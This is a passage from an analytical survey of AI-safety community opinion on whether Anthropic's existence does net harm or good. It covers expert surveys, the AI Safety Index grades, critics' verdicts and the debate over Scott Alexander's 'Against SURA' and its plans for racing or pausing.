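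Even the favourable answers are weaker evidence of support for the company than they seem. The eighth contributor argued that one more researcher would hardly speed up the field, since around 6,000 authors had attended a leading machine learning conference in 2021, while a safety-minded researcher could have a lot of influence inside a lab. The contributor added that the point about speed does not apply to large actors such as labs and funders. Someone could therefore advise a friend to join Anthropic because one employee barely affects the race, while believing that the company as a whole makes the race much worse.

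The 11 replies also don't show how common each opinion was. 80,000 Hours picked people it knew disagreed, so a count would mostly reflect whom it asked.

In 2024, the company AE Studio ran a larger survey of about 125 alignment researchers. It recruited nearly all of them through open posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum rather than by invitation, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. Respondents included at least one person from Anthropic, and 18 per cent said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

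*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that researchers generally disagreed that "alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done". They also rejected the idea that advancing capabilities and working on alignment are mutually exclusive. The paper reports no question about any particular lab, but these answers support part of Anthropic's case, because a company that does both needs them to be compatible. Yet roughly two-thirds of respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. A researcher can accept that some safety work makes models more capable without accepting that a safety company should race to build the most capable ones.

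The researchers also guessed what their colleagues thought, and were often wrong. They expected most of the community to see capabilities and alignment as incompatible, but most of it did not. Since people in the field can misjudge its opinion on such a basic question, they may also misjudge its opinion of Anthropic.

### Experts who grade the companies

In 2023 researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) invited 92 experts from labs, academia and civil society to say what AGI developers should do. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports how strongly the 51 respondents agreed or disagreed with 50 statements. GovAI's summary of the results, *New Survey*, reports broad support for many of the practices. The survey's instructions named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples of AGI developers, but respondents did not rate how well any company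 followed the practices.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the closest thing to experts rating the labs. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published it in July. Seven invited reviewers graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. The reviewers included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and David Krueger, a machine learning professor who works on existential risk. Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

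| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B− | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− |
| Overall score (maximum 4.3) | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |

The institute gave reviewers 37 indicators in the six domains and let them decide how much each indicator should count. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the domains. Existential safety, the domain closest to the AI safety community's main concern, therefore makes up only a sixth of the overall score. It is also Anthropic's worst domain, where its letter grade is no better than OpenAI's. If existential safety counted for half, Anthropic would still rank first, but its overall grade would drop to about a C.

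The ranking supports the claim that Anthropic has better safety practices than its rivals. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic had the best score in every domain. By July 2026 OpenAI had overtaken it in risk assessment, though by less than a letter grade. But the reviewers graded against absolute standards, and a C+ is far from an endorsement. They criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", and the institute recommended that it restore its earlier commitments to pause.

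None of the 37 indicators measures whether a company's existence speeds up its competitors, so the grades don't measure the company's net impact. Other comparisons of the labs, such as those by the nonprofit SaferAI and the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, also assess what companies do about safety rather than their net impact.

The index relies mostly on public information, so its scores may reflect openness rather than good practice. The institute counted engagement with its own questionnaire under information sharing, and Anthropic was one of five companies that responded. But Anthropic would still come first if the information-sharing domain were left out.

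The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, and not every reviewer graded every domain, so readers cannot tell whether the panel agreed that Anthropic should rank first or whether a few high marks put it there. Krueger's public comment on the results, in the institute's online summary, was about the industry as a whole. He called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

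## Stated verdicts that Anthropic does net harm

Several people in the AI safety community have said publicly that Anthropic has made the world more dangerous. Others sound just as angry but make a narrower complaint, such as that the company breaks its promises or plays down the danger. Counting both groups together would overstate how many people think the world would be safer without Anthropic.

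### Verdicts on the company's overall effect

In March 2024, Oliver Habryka, whose organisation runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had overall "caused a lot of harm". He was commenting in the thread where users were voting on statements about the company. He thought Anthropic was one of the main drivers of an arms race in AI capabilities and had badly distorted the incentives of a large part of the AI safety and governance field. His comment mentions no benefits, so readers cannot tell how much good he had weighed against these harms.

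Habryka's remarks from 2026 are narrower. Early that year Amodei published an essay on the dangers of powerful AI, and Habryka was among those who objected to its commitment to racing. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, broadly agreed with Habryka. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, quotes Habryka as saying he now thinks that more of the people one level below Amodei and the leaders of Open Philanthropy have reasonable beliefs. Habryka did not use either remark to take back what he said about the company.

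The longest case against Anthropic in the 2024 thread came from Aysja Johnson (username aysja), who also argued that a company that stops for every ambiguous warning sign will lose its investors. Johnson was "currently not thrilled that Anthropic exists" and expected its strategy to be "net bad for humanity, given how the landscape currently looks". This verdict depended on the significant probability Johnson gave to capabilities running far ahead of safety. Johnson thought the strategy might make sense if they did not.

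aysja also made an argument that does not depend on whether Anthropic raises or lowers the risk. According to aysja, Anthropic put the chance of a pessimistic scenario, in which extinction is possible, at about a third, and most people would rightly be furious to learn this. Taking such a gamble on everyone's behalf without asking them is wrong, aysja argued, and it does not become acceptable because somebody else would do it anyway. A person could accept this and still believe that Anthropic has made extinction less likely.

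Mikhail Samin wrote that dozens of people work on capabilities at Anthropic because they think it is net positive for Anthropic to be at the frontier, though they would refuse the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He disagreed with them, writing "It is not net-positive." He thought that some people at Anthropic do very useful safety work, but that it is useful mostly because it confirms MIRI's predictions about how hard alignment is. He did not expect it to help much in aligning a superintelligence any time soon.

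Hardly anyone has put a number on the harm. In April 2025 a LessWrong user asked others to score the leading AI companies by their effect on the future per dollar spent. On the suggested scale, the worst company would score −100 and a company that did some good might score +50. One commenter gave an average company −100 and Anthropic −75. The commenter thought Anthropic made things worse by adding competition, but that a superintelligence it controlled would be a bit less likely to kill everyone than one controlled by anybody else. The commenter also guessed that most AI companies care about safety 10 per cent as much as they should, and that Anthropic cares 15 per cent as much as it should.

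The −75 is a median guess about the harm done per dollar spent, so Anthropic could still do more harm than an average company. If it spends over a third more than the average company, its total harm is greater even at the lower rate. The commenter also saw a significant chance, though below 50 per cent, that Anthropic was the worst company of all. If that chance is 40 per cent and Anthropic would then score −150, the median is still −75, but the mean is −105 (0.6 × −75 plus 0.4 × −150), slightly worse than the average company's score.

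Another commenter in that thread wrote that plausible estimates of Anthropic's effect spanned orders of magnitude but were all negative, and that Anthropic was doing more damage than OpenAI.

The most recent verdict came from Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a team that built research infrastructure, and left in the summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) praised the company's alignment research, its work with politicians, and costly decisions such as delaying its next large training run, but still found it "hard to justify Anthropic's net impact on the world". Zarkesh does not ask Anthropic to close, and thinks the company is now in an extraordinary position to do good, provided it questions some of the beliefs that got it there.

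### Criticism of how Anthropic behaves

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, MIRI president Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), addressed the argument that AI companies cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. On whether that makes it right to take part, he wrote "I don't have a confident answer". But he was confident that anyone who takes on the job of building superintelligence has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

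Soares argued that Anthropic fails this test by the standards of its own leaders. In September 2026 the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei turned to the resignation of Jacob Coxon and insisted that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost immediately. If Soares is right, Amodei missed a chance to warn a large audience. But a company could miss every such chance and still lower the risk through its research, or take every one and still raise the risk by speeding up the race. (The MisAnthropic Statement, which Soares signed the same month, has the same limit.)

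Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that everyone will die if any company builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques. Their argument applies equally to all developers and does not by itself show that having one more of them has made the world more dangerous.

Bensinger came closer to a verdict in April 2026. He had said that effective altruism's effect on the risk from AI was only about 55 per cent likely to be positive, and someone asked him what the bad parts were. He talked mostly about Anthropic and the money, staff and support it had received from the movement. This implies that he thinks the company has done net harm. The 55 per cent is about effective altruism as a whole, so someone could give that figure and still think Anthropic a disaster, because of everything else the movement has done.

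Most of Bensinger's charges are about Anthropic's conduct. He accused it of lying to the public about whether its responsible scaling policy was binding, and to investors about whether the company would speed up AI progress. He also said it was deliberately pursuing recursive self-improvement, which might take years off the time remaining. He thought Anthropic "may or may not be slightly better than OpenAI" and said his criticism did not depend on whether it was. He argued that building something that endangers everyone is so bad by default that a company has to do truly excellent work in raising the alarm before it can begin to justify itself.

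Bensinger later called his first post sloppy and apologised for making his criticism of effective altruism sound harsher than he meant. He had also failed to distinguish the current views of Amodei and a few other leaders from habits he saw across the movement. The apology covered his treatment of effective altruists and Open Philanthropy's staff, but not what he had said about Anthropic.

*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, by the LessWrong user CA23 (2026), examines Anthropic's plan in more detail than most critics have, inferring it from the company's behaviour. On this reading, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It would then pause and use up its lead over rivals on alignment research. After that, it would let AI systems improve themselves rapidly and gamble on a pivotal act, a single decisive step that ends the danger from other developers.

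CA23 called this strategy "deeply flawed", partly because Anthropic will probably have a lead of less than a month. If the alignment research needs a year, a company with a month's lead has to choose between cutting the research short and letting a rival overtake it. CA23 also listed six points in the strategy's favour, including that it may be the best one available if the risk of misalignment is negligible, and that Anthropic has probably led some of its competitors to adopt better safety practices.

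Samin also published a longer attack on Anthropic, listing commitments he thought its leaders had broken or quietly dropped. One reader agreed that somebody should collect such evidence but thought Samin was trying to lower trust in the company when he should have been trying to find out what was going on there. This reader pointed out that leaders sometimes have to change their minds, so a gap between an old statement and a new action is only partial evidence of deceit. Even proven deceit would mainly be evidence about whether to believe Anthropic's next promise.

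In a 2025 LessWrong discussion, *anthropic and taking technical philosophy more seriously*, one participant also separated Anthropic's conduct from its effect. They shared the worry that the company does not prioritize thinking about the future, and found no sign of careful thinking about misalignment in what it had published. But they did not consider this a very serious failing, because they did not see detailed thinking about what needs to happen as an especially good way to steer research or a company's strategy.

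### Has Anthropic made the race faster?

The most common charge is that Anthropic has brought dangerous AI closer. Zarkesh described three ways this could have happened: Anthropic builds more capable models itself, Chinese developers catch up by training their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's models (distillation), and Anthropic's success pushes OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement.

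Each of these depends on what would have happened without Anthropic. Chinese developers could have distilled OpenAI's models instead, so Anthropic contributed only whatever they gained from copying Claude rather than the next best model. OpenAI and Google would still have competed with each other. If investors had put the same money into other companies, as one of Samin's opponents argued, those companies would have done some of the work Anthropic did.

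Samin's remark about the dozens of capabilities researchers is the best answer to this, if true. Researchers who would refuse such work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind add to the race, rather than just changing employers like those who would otherwise have joined OpenAI. Bensinger made a similar point about effective altruists in general. He is usually a little sceptical of blaming someone for speeding up AI, because another person might have done the same thing. He found this excuse less convincing for effective altruists, since few other people have their combination of traits and views.

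In a 2025 essay, Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, traced the acceleration of AI development to before Anthropic existed. He described five courses of action by the company's leading researchers, starting with their work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. Ellen wrote that some managers at OpenAI publicly committed to supporting safety and others did not, but that all of them worked together to accelerate development.

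Ellen's history is stronger evidence against the founders than against the company. If they were already speeding up AI at OpenAI, they might have continued there, and founding Anthropic may have sped it up less than the company's later output suggests. Ellen also uses a broader idea of safety than most of the other critics. He argued that a company that cannot keep its products from harming people today has no sound basis for believing that larger versions won't harm future generations. By that standard, Anthropic could be doing harm even if it had no effect on when superintelligence arrives.

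Estimates of how much individual releases speed up rivals vary widely. One LessWrong user guessed that Claude 3 would speed OpenAI up by three months. A writer on the EA Forum thought it was unlikely to speed OpenAI up at all, and believed that Anthropic's presence at the frontier had improved OpenAI's alignment research and commitments. The same writer conceded that OpenAI might invest less in alignment if its lead were smaller. Nobody outside OpenAI could easily check these guesses.

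Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes often about AI risk, argued against Bensinger in April 2026 that even if critics are right that Anthropic has brought superintelligence two years closer, this would not prove that the company has done net harm. He said that what matters is the time between the world recognizing the danger and the danger arriving. A slower race would have delayed both by the same amount, he said, so the extra years would not have helped.

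Invented dates make the argument easier to test. Suppose that without Anthropic, dangerous AI would arrive in 2032 and the world would have adequate laws and safety methods in 2033, a year too late. With Anthropic, the AI arrives in 2030. If more capable models also alarm governments and help researchers, so that the world is ready in 2031, the gap is still a year and the acceleration has made no difference. If the world is ready only in 2032, the gap doubles to two years. If Anthropic's research and its influence on others make the world ready in 2029, a year before the AI arrives, the company has prevented the failure despite speeding up the race.

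Alexander's conclusion therefore depends on whether preparation keeps pace with capability. In a 2024 comment, aysja thought researchers still had so much to learn from existing models that further safety work was nowhere near requiring larger ones, which is a reason to doubt that it does. If so, extra years without more capable AI would have been valuable even if governments had paid no attention. Treaties also take time to negotiate, and a more capable model does not necessarily shorten the talks.

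Alexander's comparison also removes more than Anthropic. In the world he imagines, no safety-minded person has joined any AI company, and the race is between xAI, Meta and OpenAI, none of which has an alignment team that does more than stop models from saying offensive things. This is too gloomy a picture of a world without Anthropic, though it may be a fair description of where he thinks MIRI's advice would have led. Some of Anthropic's safety researchers might have worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind and had some influence there.

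Amodei's defence has a different gap, because it takes the number of developers as given. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that in a world where a sizable number of developers can build powerful AI, it matters enormously how they build it, including how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Critics such as Habryka complain that Anthropic increased the number of developers and made the others go faster, and a careful newcomer can still do harm if its arrival makes the others less careful.

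Some defenders ask what critics would have the company do now. One wrote that people who expect doom spend much of their effort sabotaging what would be one of the best bets if they are wrong, and have no clear path to victory if they are right. The same person asked how a slowdown at Anthropic would lead to a worldwide stop. Another defender told a critic that it would be easier to argue with a specific alternative. The critic answered that people who believe someone is endangering their friends and family may reasonably try to stop it without first working out exactly why they disagree. That is a fair reply about the duties of protesters, but a claim about net impact always needs an alternative for comparison.

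### Talent and judgement

Habryka also charged that Anthropic distorts the incentives of the people who are supposed to be watching it. The commenter who gave only negative scores ranked Anthropic below OpenAI mainly for this reason. This commenter thought no company is more effective at getting people who care about extinction to sell out, keep quiet and accept the financial incentives for more capable AI, and that the same had been true of OpenAI while the Amodei siblings were there. Bensinger thought that much of the extinction-focused part of effective altruism now works as a talent pipeline for Anthropic.

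Whether this recruitment is harmful depends on what the recruits do and what they would have done elsewhere. Anthropic employs capabilities researchers of the kind Samin described, but also people like Carlsmith, who joined to help design Claude's character. Alexander credited Anthropic with directing a substantial share of the world's computing power to the work of Jan Leike, who leads alignment research there. An independent group could not have offered him nearly as much. But a researcher who joins a company may become less willing to criticise it, so the public may lose a critic even if the research goes well.

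Zarkesh gave the most specific account of how working at Anthropic might affect judgement. Much of the company's case for staying at the frontier is that it does not trust anyone else to lead. Trusting OpenAI more would weaken the case for Anthropic's own speed, so its staff have a reason to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. Zarkesh also thought that people who see themselves as altruists find it extraordinarily uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. Zarkesh recognised the extent of this in their own thinking only after leaving.

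The letter applies this to negotiations over slowing down. OpenAI had recently published figures on how well its models predict text. These figures show how quickly its base models are improving, and leading companies normally guard them closely. Zarkesh called the publication an olive branch, since it could help the companies agree on a common measure for pacing development. Any such measure is open to reasonable objections, and Zarkesh feared that Anthropic would struggle to separate those objections from its own interest in staying ahead. Zarkesh also accepted that OpenAI may favour this measure because the company would do well under it.

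Anthropic's staff might have an incentive to distrust OpenAI and still be right to distrust it. Zarkesh's own view changed during three months of conversations with employees of other companies, AI safety people and journalists, who could have influences and interests of their own. The argument gives outsiders a reason to discount the confidence of people at Anthropic, but it does not show whether the company's existence is good or bad.

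Working at Anthropic also does not seem to make everyone agree with its leaders. In the 2025 discussion about technical philosophy, one participant thought that the typical opinionated member of Anthropic's alignment science team held views closer to the participant's own than to the leadership's. This weakens the charge that Anthropic captures people's judgement, though employees who disagree in private do little for public debate.

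### False reassurance

The commenter who scored Anthropic at −75 feared most that its visible but insufficient concern for safety would create a false sense of security and so prevent good regulation. Bensinger blamed the company's communications, complaining that Amodei had told lawmakers that long-term risks were too abstract and distant to tackle directly, and that it might be best to practise on more immediate ones first. Bensinger thought it indefensible to call the dangers of powerful AI distant when Amodei expected it within years.

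Bensinger also quoted Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thought Amodei's 2026 essay strongly implied that Anthropic would not be taking unreasonable risks if it had a small lead it could use to be more cautious. Greenblatt disagreed and expected that many of Anthropic's safety staff did too. Mowshowitz took the essay's message to be that AI might kill everyone, but that people should be careful not to say so too plainly or ask for anything too burdensome.

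Alexander replied that Amodei has warned people repeatedly. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, and has called it absurd for policymakers to shrug off the risk. Bensinger answered that a few frightening passages are not enough. He wanted to know what the average statement from Anthropic conveys to someone who knows nothing about the subject, with more weight on the statements the company promotes most. Researchers could measure this by giving ordinary readers a sample of the company's announcements, interviews and testimony, then asking how dangerous they think AI is.

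Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, thought that both men had misunderstood the situation. He believed that Amodei is reasonably honest and puts the chance of catastrophic misalignment below 5 per cent, a position Shlegeris considers indefensible. An estimate that low is compatible with the 25 per cent figure, which can also include misuse, war and other disasters. If Shlegeris is right, the accusation of deceit is wrong, but a government that relaxes because of Amodei's mistaken estimate is still as badly prepared as if he had lied.

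To show net harm, critics would also have to show that governments would be more alarmed if Anthropic did not exist. Zarkesh, otherwise a severe critic of the company, credits it with an enormous amount of work to raise awareness of the risks. But the letter also says that Anthropic's dogmatic and hawkish views of China and of its competitors have held back cooperation within the United States and between countries. On legislation, Anthropic supported California's SB 53, but Mowshowitz thought that a federal bill it drafted in 2026 was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

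### Why MIRI and its opponents can read the same evidence differently

Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks the problems are difficult but solvable with its methods, while someone who thinks they are far beyond those methods will find the outlook grim whoever leads. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the verdict can depend on how hard someone thinks the problems are. Suppose two people agree that only a worldwide halt can remove the danger completely, and that Anthropic's reassurance has cut the chance of a halt from 10 to 8 per cent. They also agree that, without a halt, Anthropic has a one in three chance of building superintelligence first.

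The pessimist puts the chance of catastrophe at 97 per cent if a rival gets there first and 95 per cent if Anthropic does. On these figures, Anthropic's existence raises the total risk from 87.3 per cent (0.90 × 97) to 88.6 per cent (0.92 × the weighted average of 96.3), so the company has done harm. The optimist puts the chance at 30 per cent for a rival and 15 per cent for Anthropic, so the company's existence lowers the total risk from 27 per cent to 23 per cent. The two agree completely about what Anthropic has done to regulation, but they reach opposite verdicts because the pessimist thinks its extra care barely reduces the risk.

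This also explains why evidence of Anthropic's good behaviour seldom impresses people who share MIRI's view. A better safety team changes the pessimist's 95 per cent estimate only slightly. To change the pessimist's mind, Anthropic would have to make a worldwide halt more likely. Soares demands something close to this when he tells the company to change the circumstances.

### Who said what

The first six rows are verdicts on Anthropic's overall effect or on having it at the frontier. The others are criticisms of its conduct, its plan, its researchers or AI developers in general.

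| Person | When and where | Claim | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver Habryka | March 2024, LessWrong | Anthropic has done a lot of harm overall | Arms race and distorted incentives in AI safety |
| aysja | 2024, LessWrong | Its strategy is probably bad for humanity as things stand | Capability is likely to outrun safety |
| Samin | LessWrong | Having Anthropic at the frontier is not net positive | Death comes sooner and is more likely |
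| Commenter who gave the −75 score | April 2025, LessWrong | Harmful, but probably less so per dollar than an average AI company | More competition, partly offset by safer control of superintelligence |
| Commenter who gave only negative scores | April 2025, LessWrong | Harmful, and more so than OpenAI | People who care about extinction sell out or keep quiet |
| Zarkesh | November 2026, open letter | Its net impact is hard to justify | Faster race and less cooperation |
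| Remmelt Ellen | 2025, EA Forum | Its leading researchers accelerated AI | Their work on GPT models and later conduct |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2025, book with Soares | Any developer of superintelligence would kill everyone | Present methods cannot make it safe |
| Bensinger | April 2026, X and LessWrong | Anthropic is grossly irresponsible | Misleading communications and pursuit of self-improving AI |
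| Soares | November 2026, Substack and LessWrong | It falls short of its leaders' own ideals | Too little effort to change the circumstances of the race |
| CA23 | November 2026, LessWrong | Its strategy is deeply flawed | Too small a lead to spend on alignment |

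## Stated verdicts that are favourable or divided

Carlsmith gave about the plainest favourable verdict in this debate when he called Anthropic net positive in expectation, a couple of weeks before he started work there. Most of the company's other defenders make the narrower argument that, with several developers racing, Anthropic would be wrong to stop now, and they say little about whether its founders should have started it. Other people, including some with inside knowledge of the company, decline to give an overall verdict.

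### The two plans in "Against SURA"

Scott Alexander published the essay "Against SURA" on LessWrong on 31 October 2026. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", a position he thinks is spreading among people who worry about AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition and summarises the essay before criticising it. By this definition, supporters of SURA believe that a company that takes alignment seriously must stop, whatever it expects its rivals to do. They believe its safety-minded employees should quit, even those who work on alignment and think their employer is better than its competitors. They also believe that a country that takes the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI, even if it expects China to keep developing it.

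Alexander sorts the alternatives into two plans. Plan A is a global pause in AI development. He thinks it is the best outcome and that people should work for it, but that it probably won't happen. Plan C covers what to do if there is no pause, and he expects a large share of the futures that go well to come from Plan C.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, breaks Plan C into four steps in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Safety-minded companies first race to widen their lead over everyone else. When AI is about to become dangerously superhuman, they agree among themselves to pause. They then put all their effort into making one AI as safe as they can. Finally, they release it at the last possible moment before the other companies catch up.

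In this plan a strong Anthropic is valuable because its lead is the time available for alignment research. If the nearest careless developer is six months behind, the careful ones can spend up to six months on safety. If Anthropic stops today, the lead passes to a company that may not use it that way. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, makes a similar case from economics: monitoring and delays cost money, and only companies with a lead and some market power can afford them. Decker also thinks AI has no realistic way of killing everyone for at least three years, so he reaches Alexander's conclusion while worrying much less. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says this did not affect his views.)

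The weakest part of Plan C is the lead, which CA23 expects to be too short. The companies also have to trust one another enough to pause together, and Alexander accepts that they may fail.

The plan also needs leaders who will give up their advantage for safety. Two weeks earlier, Alexander (2026) had argued in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that AI company leaders' warnings are sincere. Dario Amodei, who had no job in technology at the time, was debating the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2013. In a 2017 interview, Amodei worried about an arms race among many developers and hoped that they could cooperate. This is good evidence against the theory that Anthropic invented the danger to sell its products. It is much weaker evidence about what Amodei would do with a month's lead and a rival close behind. His early worry about a race is also close to what critics now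 say about Anthropic.

CA23 rejects the strategy but offers some further points in its favour. Preventing extinction is very hard, and Anthropic has one of the few fully worked-out plans for doing so. Commercial success gives the company influence over policy. CA23 also considers Anthropic's models obviously better aligned in everyday ways than OpenAI's. This is a reason to prefer Anthropic to OpenAI, but everyday good behaviour may not last in systems far more capable than their makers.

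Alexander's essay takes the AI race as given, so it is best read as addressing whether Anthropic should continue and whether it is acceptable for people who care about safety to work there.

### Would stopping alone help?

Alexander objects to SURA mainly because it ruins Plan C for the sake of Plan A. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks the strategy makes sense only to someone who believes some combination of the following: alignment is close to hopeless, at least under Plan C; racing is wrong whatever its results; racing uses up valuable time; and resignations help bring about a pause.

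A formula shows how much depends on the first of these. If *a* is the chance of a global pause, *s* the chance of survival with a pause and *c* the chance of survival without one, the overall chance of survival is *as* + (1 − *a*)*c*. Suppose, with invented figures, that *a* is 10 per cent, *s* is 90 per cent and *c* is 50 per cent, which gives an overall chance of 54 per cent. If *c* falls to 40 per cent when Anthropic stops, *a* has to rise from 10 to 28 per cent to keep the overall chance the same. For a pessimist who thinks *c* is 5 per cent and would fall to 4 if Anthropic stopped, *a* has to rise only from 10 to about 11 per cent.

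Alexander thinks SURA also makes a pause less likely, so he thinks no figures could justify it. Mowshowitz disagrees about the direction of both effects. He grants that extreme versions could damage Plan C, but expects reasonable ones to improve the odds under either plan. He concedes that Alexander's strongest point is that many of the good outcomes may have to come from Plan C, and he doesn't claim to know how hard alignment would be in that case. Both support a global pause, and Mowshowitz thinks the practical differences between them are smaller than they look.

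The two men's disagreement is easiest to examine on the question of resignations. Mowshowitz thinks people who quit a major lab and raise the alarm obviously have an effect. An earlier essay by Alexander partly supports this. In it, he tries to show sceptics that the danger is real by citing people who left AI companies to warn the public, among them Jacob Coxon, who probably gave up millions of dollars in Anthropic shares. A defender of Alexander could answer that a few such departures help, but that Plan C fails if every careful employee leaves. That is plausible, but the question then becomes how many people should quit, and neither man gives a number.

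Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, objects in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander chose the weakest version of his opponents' position. Irving proposes that one leading company stop its capabilities research and define the pause in whatever way suits its own teams. Staff would move to alignment or existing products, and the company would start training again if nobody else paused. Such a pause gives up only part of the company's lead, so a person who values a strong Anthropic for Alexander's reasons could still want it to pause first.

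Irving also disputes that companies would find it easier to promise a pause on condition that others join. To keep such a promise, a company has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have really stopped, and companies seldom act on such evidence. His own version has the same difficulty, because a company that pauses first still has to judge whether the others have followed, though only after its pause has begun.

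Alexander believes that rationalist and effective altruist circles now have a consensus in favour of SURA, but none of the polls can confirm this. Many respondents to AE Studio's survey and Denkenberger's poll wanted to slow or pause AI, but none of them had to say whether one company should stop alone. LessWrong users gave Irving's post criticising Alexander 438 points, which shows that many readers valued the criticism, but the post defends a milder position than the one Alexander attacked.

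### Is it right to race because you are careful?

Buterin's objection is mostly moral. He compares Plan C with a technology entrepreneur's blunt call for American dominance and concludes that they amount to the same thing in practice. In both, the argument is that powerful AI is dangerous and "we" are the good side, so we must build it first.

Buterin argues against Alexander using a distinction Alexander made in an essay from the 2010s. Symmetric weapons, such as violence, work equally well for anyone, while asymmetric ones, such as honest debate, work better for people who are right. Buterin thinks Plan C relies on a symmetric weapon, because any developer that believes in its good intentions can follow the plan, whether or not the belief is true. He would rather people act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, a principle he traces to the Golden Rule and Kant.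 He thinks AI circles around San Francisco have moved from seeking a large coalition to serving a small one.

If Anthropic and OpenAI each regard themselves as the careful company and the other as the threat, both will race to get ahead, and neither will see the other as a partner when the time comes to pause. Zarkesh's account of how Anthropic's staff need to distrust OpenAI makes this more than a theoretical worry. Defenders of Plan C have to explain how companies that have spent years using each other's faults to justify their speed would then agree to stop.

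Buterin also sympathises with Chinese and other labs that publish their models' weights, the trained numbers that let anyone run a model. He describes a school of thought that expects AI to be about as important as the industrial revolution and wants all of humanity to share it, rather than a few people in one country. People who hold this view would think a long lead for one American company is bad in itself, even if the company is careful. Alexander's case would do little to persuade them because it treats the lead as the main benefit. Buterin claims only medium confidence in all this and thinks anyone with more is "totally crazy".

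Alexander's answer appears at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). He repeats that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He rejects the idea that people should press the better side to surrender if bargaining fails. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils and would not ask their candidates to drop out halfway through a race. He thinks war is evil but would not ask Ukraine to lay down its arms, and he wants nuclear disarmament but not by one country alone.

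Ben Pace, who works at Lightcone, thinks these comparisons leave out what makes AI different. In one of his own, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a second militia plans to seize power first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it defeats the cartels, should reward the second militia or arrest it too. In another, a company that works on AI safety decides to build a doomsday device because its people are more upstanding than the competition.

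Alexander's analogies put the reader in the place of a voter, or a country at war, who cannot make the other side stop, whereas the Mexican government in Pace's analogy can punish both militias. If governments are able and willing to restrain every AI developer, Pace's comparison fits better, and Anthropic's good intentions are no reason to exempt it. Otherwise Alexander's fits better, though it leaves out the possibility that the winner's AI kills everyone. It supports Anthropic only if a careful company's superintelligence would be considerably safer than anyone else's, which is a technical question that can't be settled by comparison with politics.

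These moral arguments, like aysja's objection to gambling without consent, could hold even if Anthropic lowers the risk. Mowshowitz says he is not a deontologist (someone who judges acts more by rules or duties than by results), but he still thinks a company needs a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone.

### People who stop short of an overall verdict

Mowshowitz thinks the best available company can still fall short. In October 2026 he credited Anthropic with bold stands, an unusual system of governance and a relatively strong safety culture, though he considered that culture inadequate. He also thought Anthropic made very good models, and called this "not entirely a good thing".

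By December, Mowshowitz was more specific about the strategy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practices, and drawing its rivals into both. He thinks this could be a fair exchange if the safest practices at the end of the second race were good enough, but that it is a poor one because they are "still woefully inadequate". He adds that a company can raise standards from second place or a tie for first, as Amodei admits.

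Amodei's best evidence for the race to the top comes from hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after hearing this from a few recruits. Mowshowitz likes the idea but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name whatever practice they expect to please it, and rivals would then overestimate how much that practice matters to applicants. Even if every recruit is honest, the method spreads only practices that job applicants care about and can see from outside.

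In 2024 Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models and had worked at Anthropic, wrote on LessWrong that it was entirely plausible the company's net impact was negative, but he said the same of almost any important actor in a complicated situation. "Plausible" could mean a 20 per cent chance or a 60 per cent one, so that remark alone is not enough to count him as a critic. He was clearer when comparing Anthropic with other labs. He expected it to push harder than any of them for policies he supported, though perhaps not as hard as he wanted.

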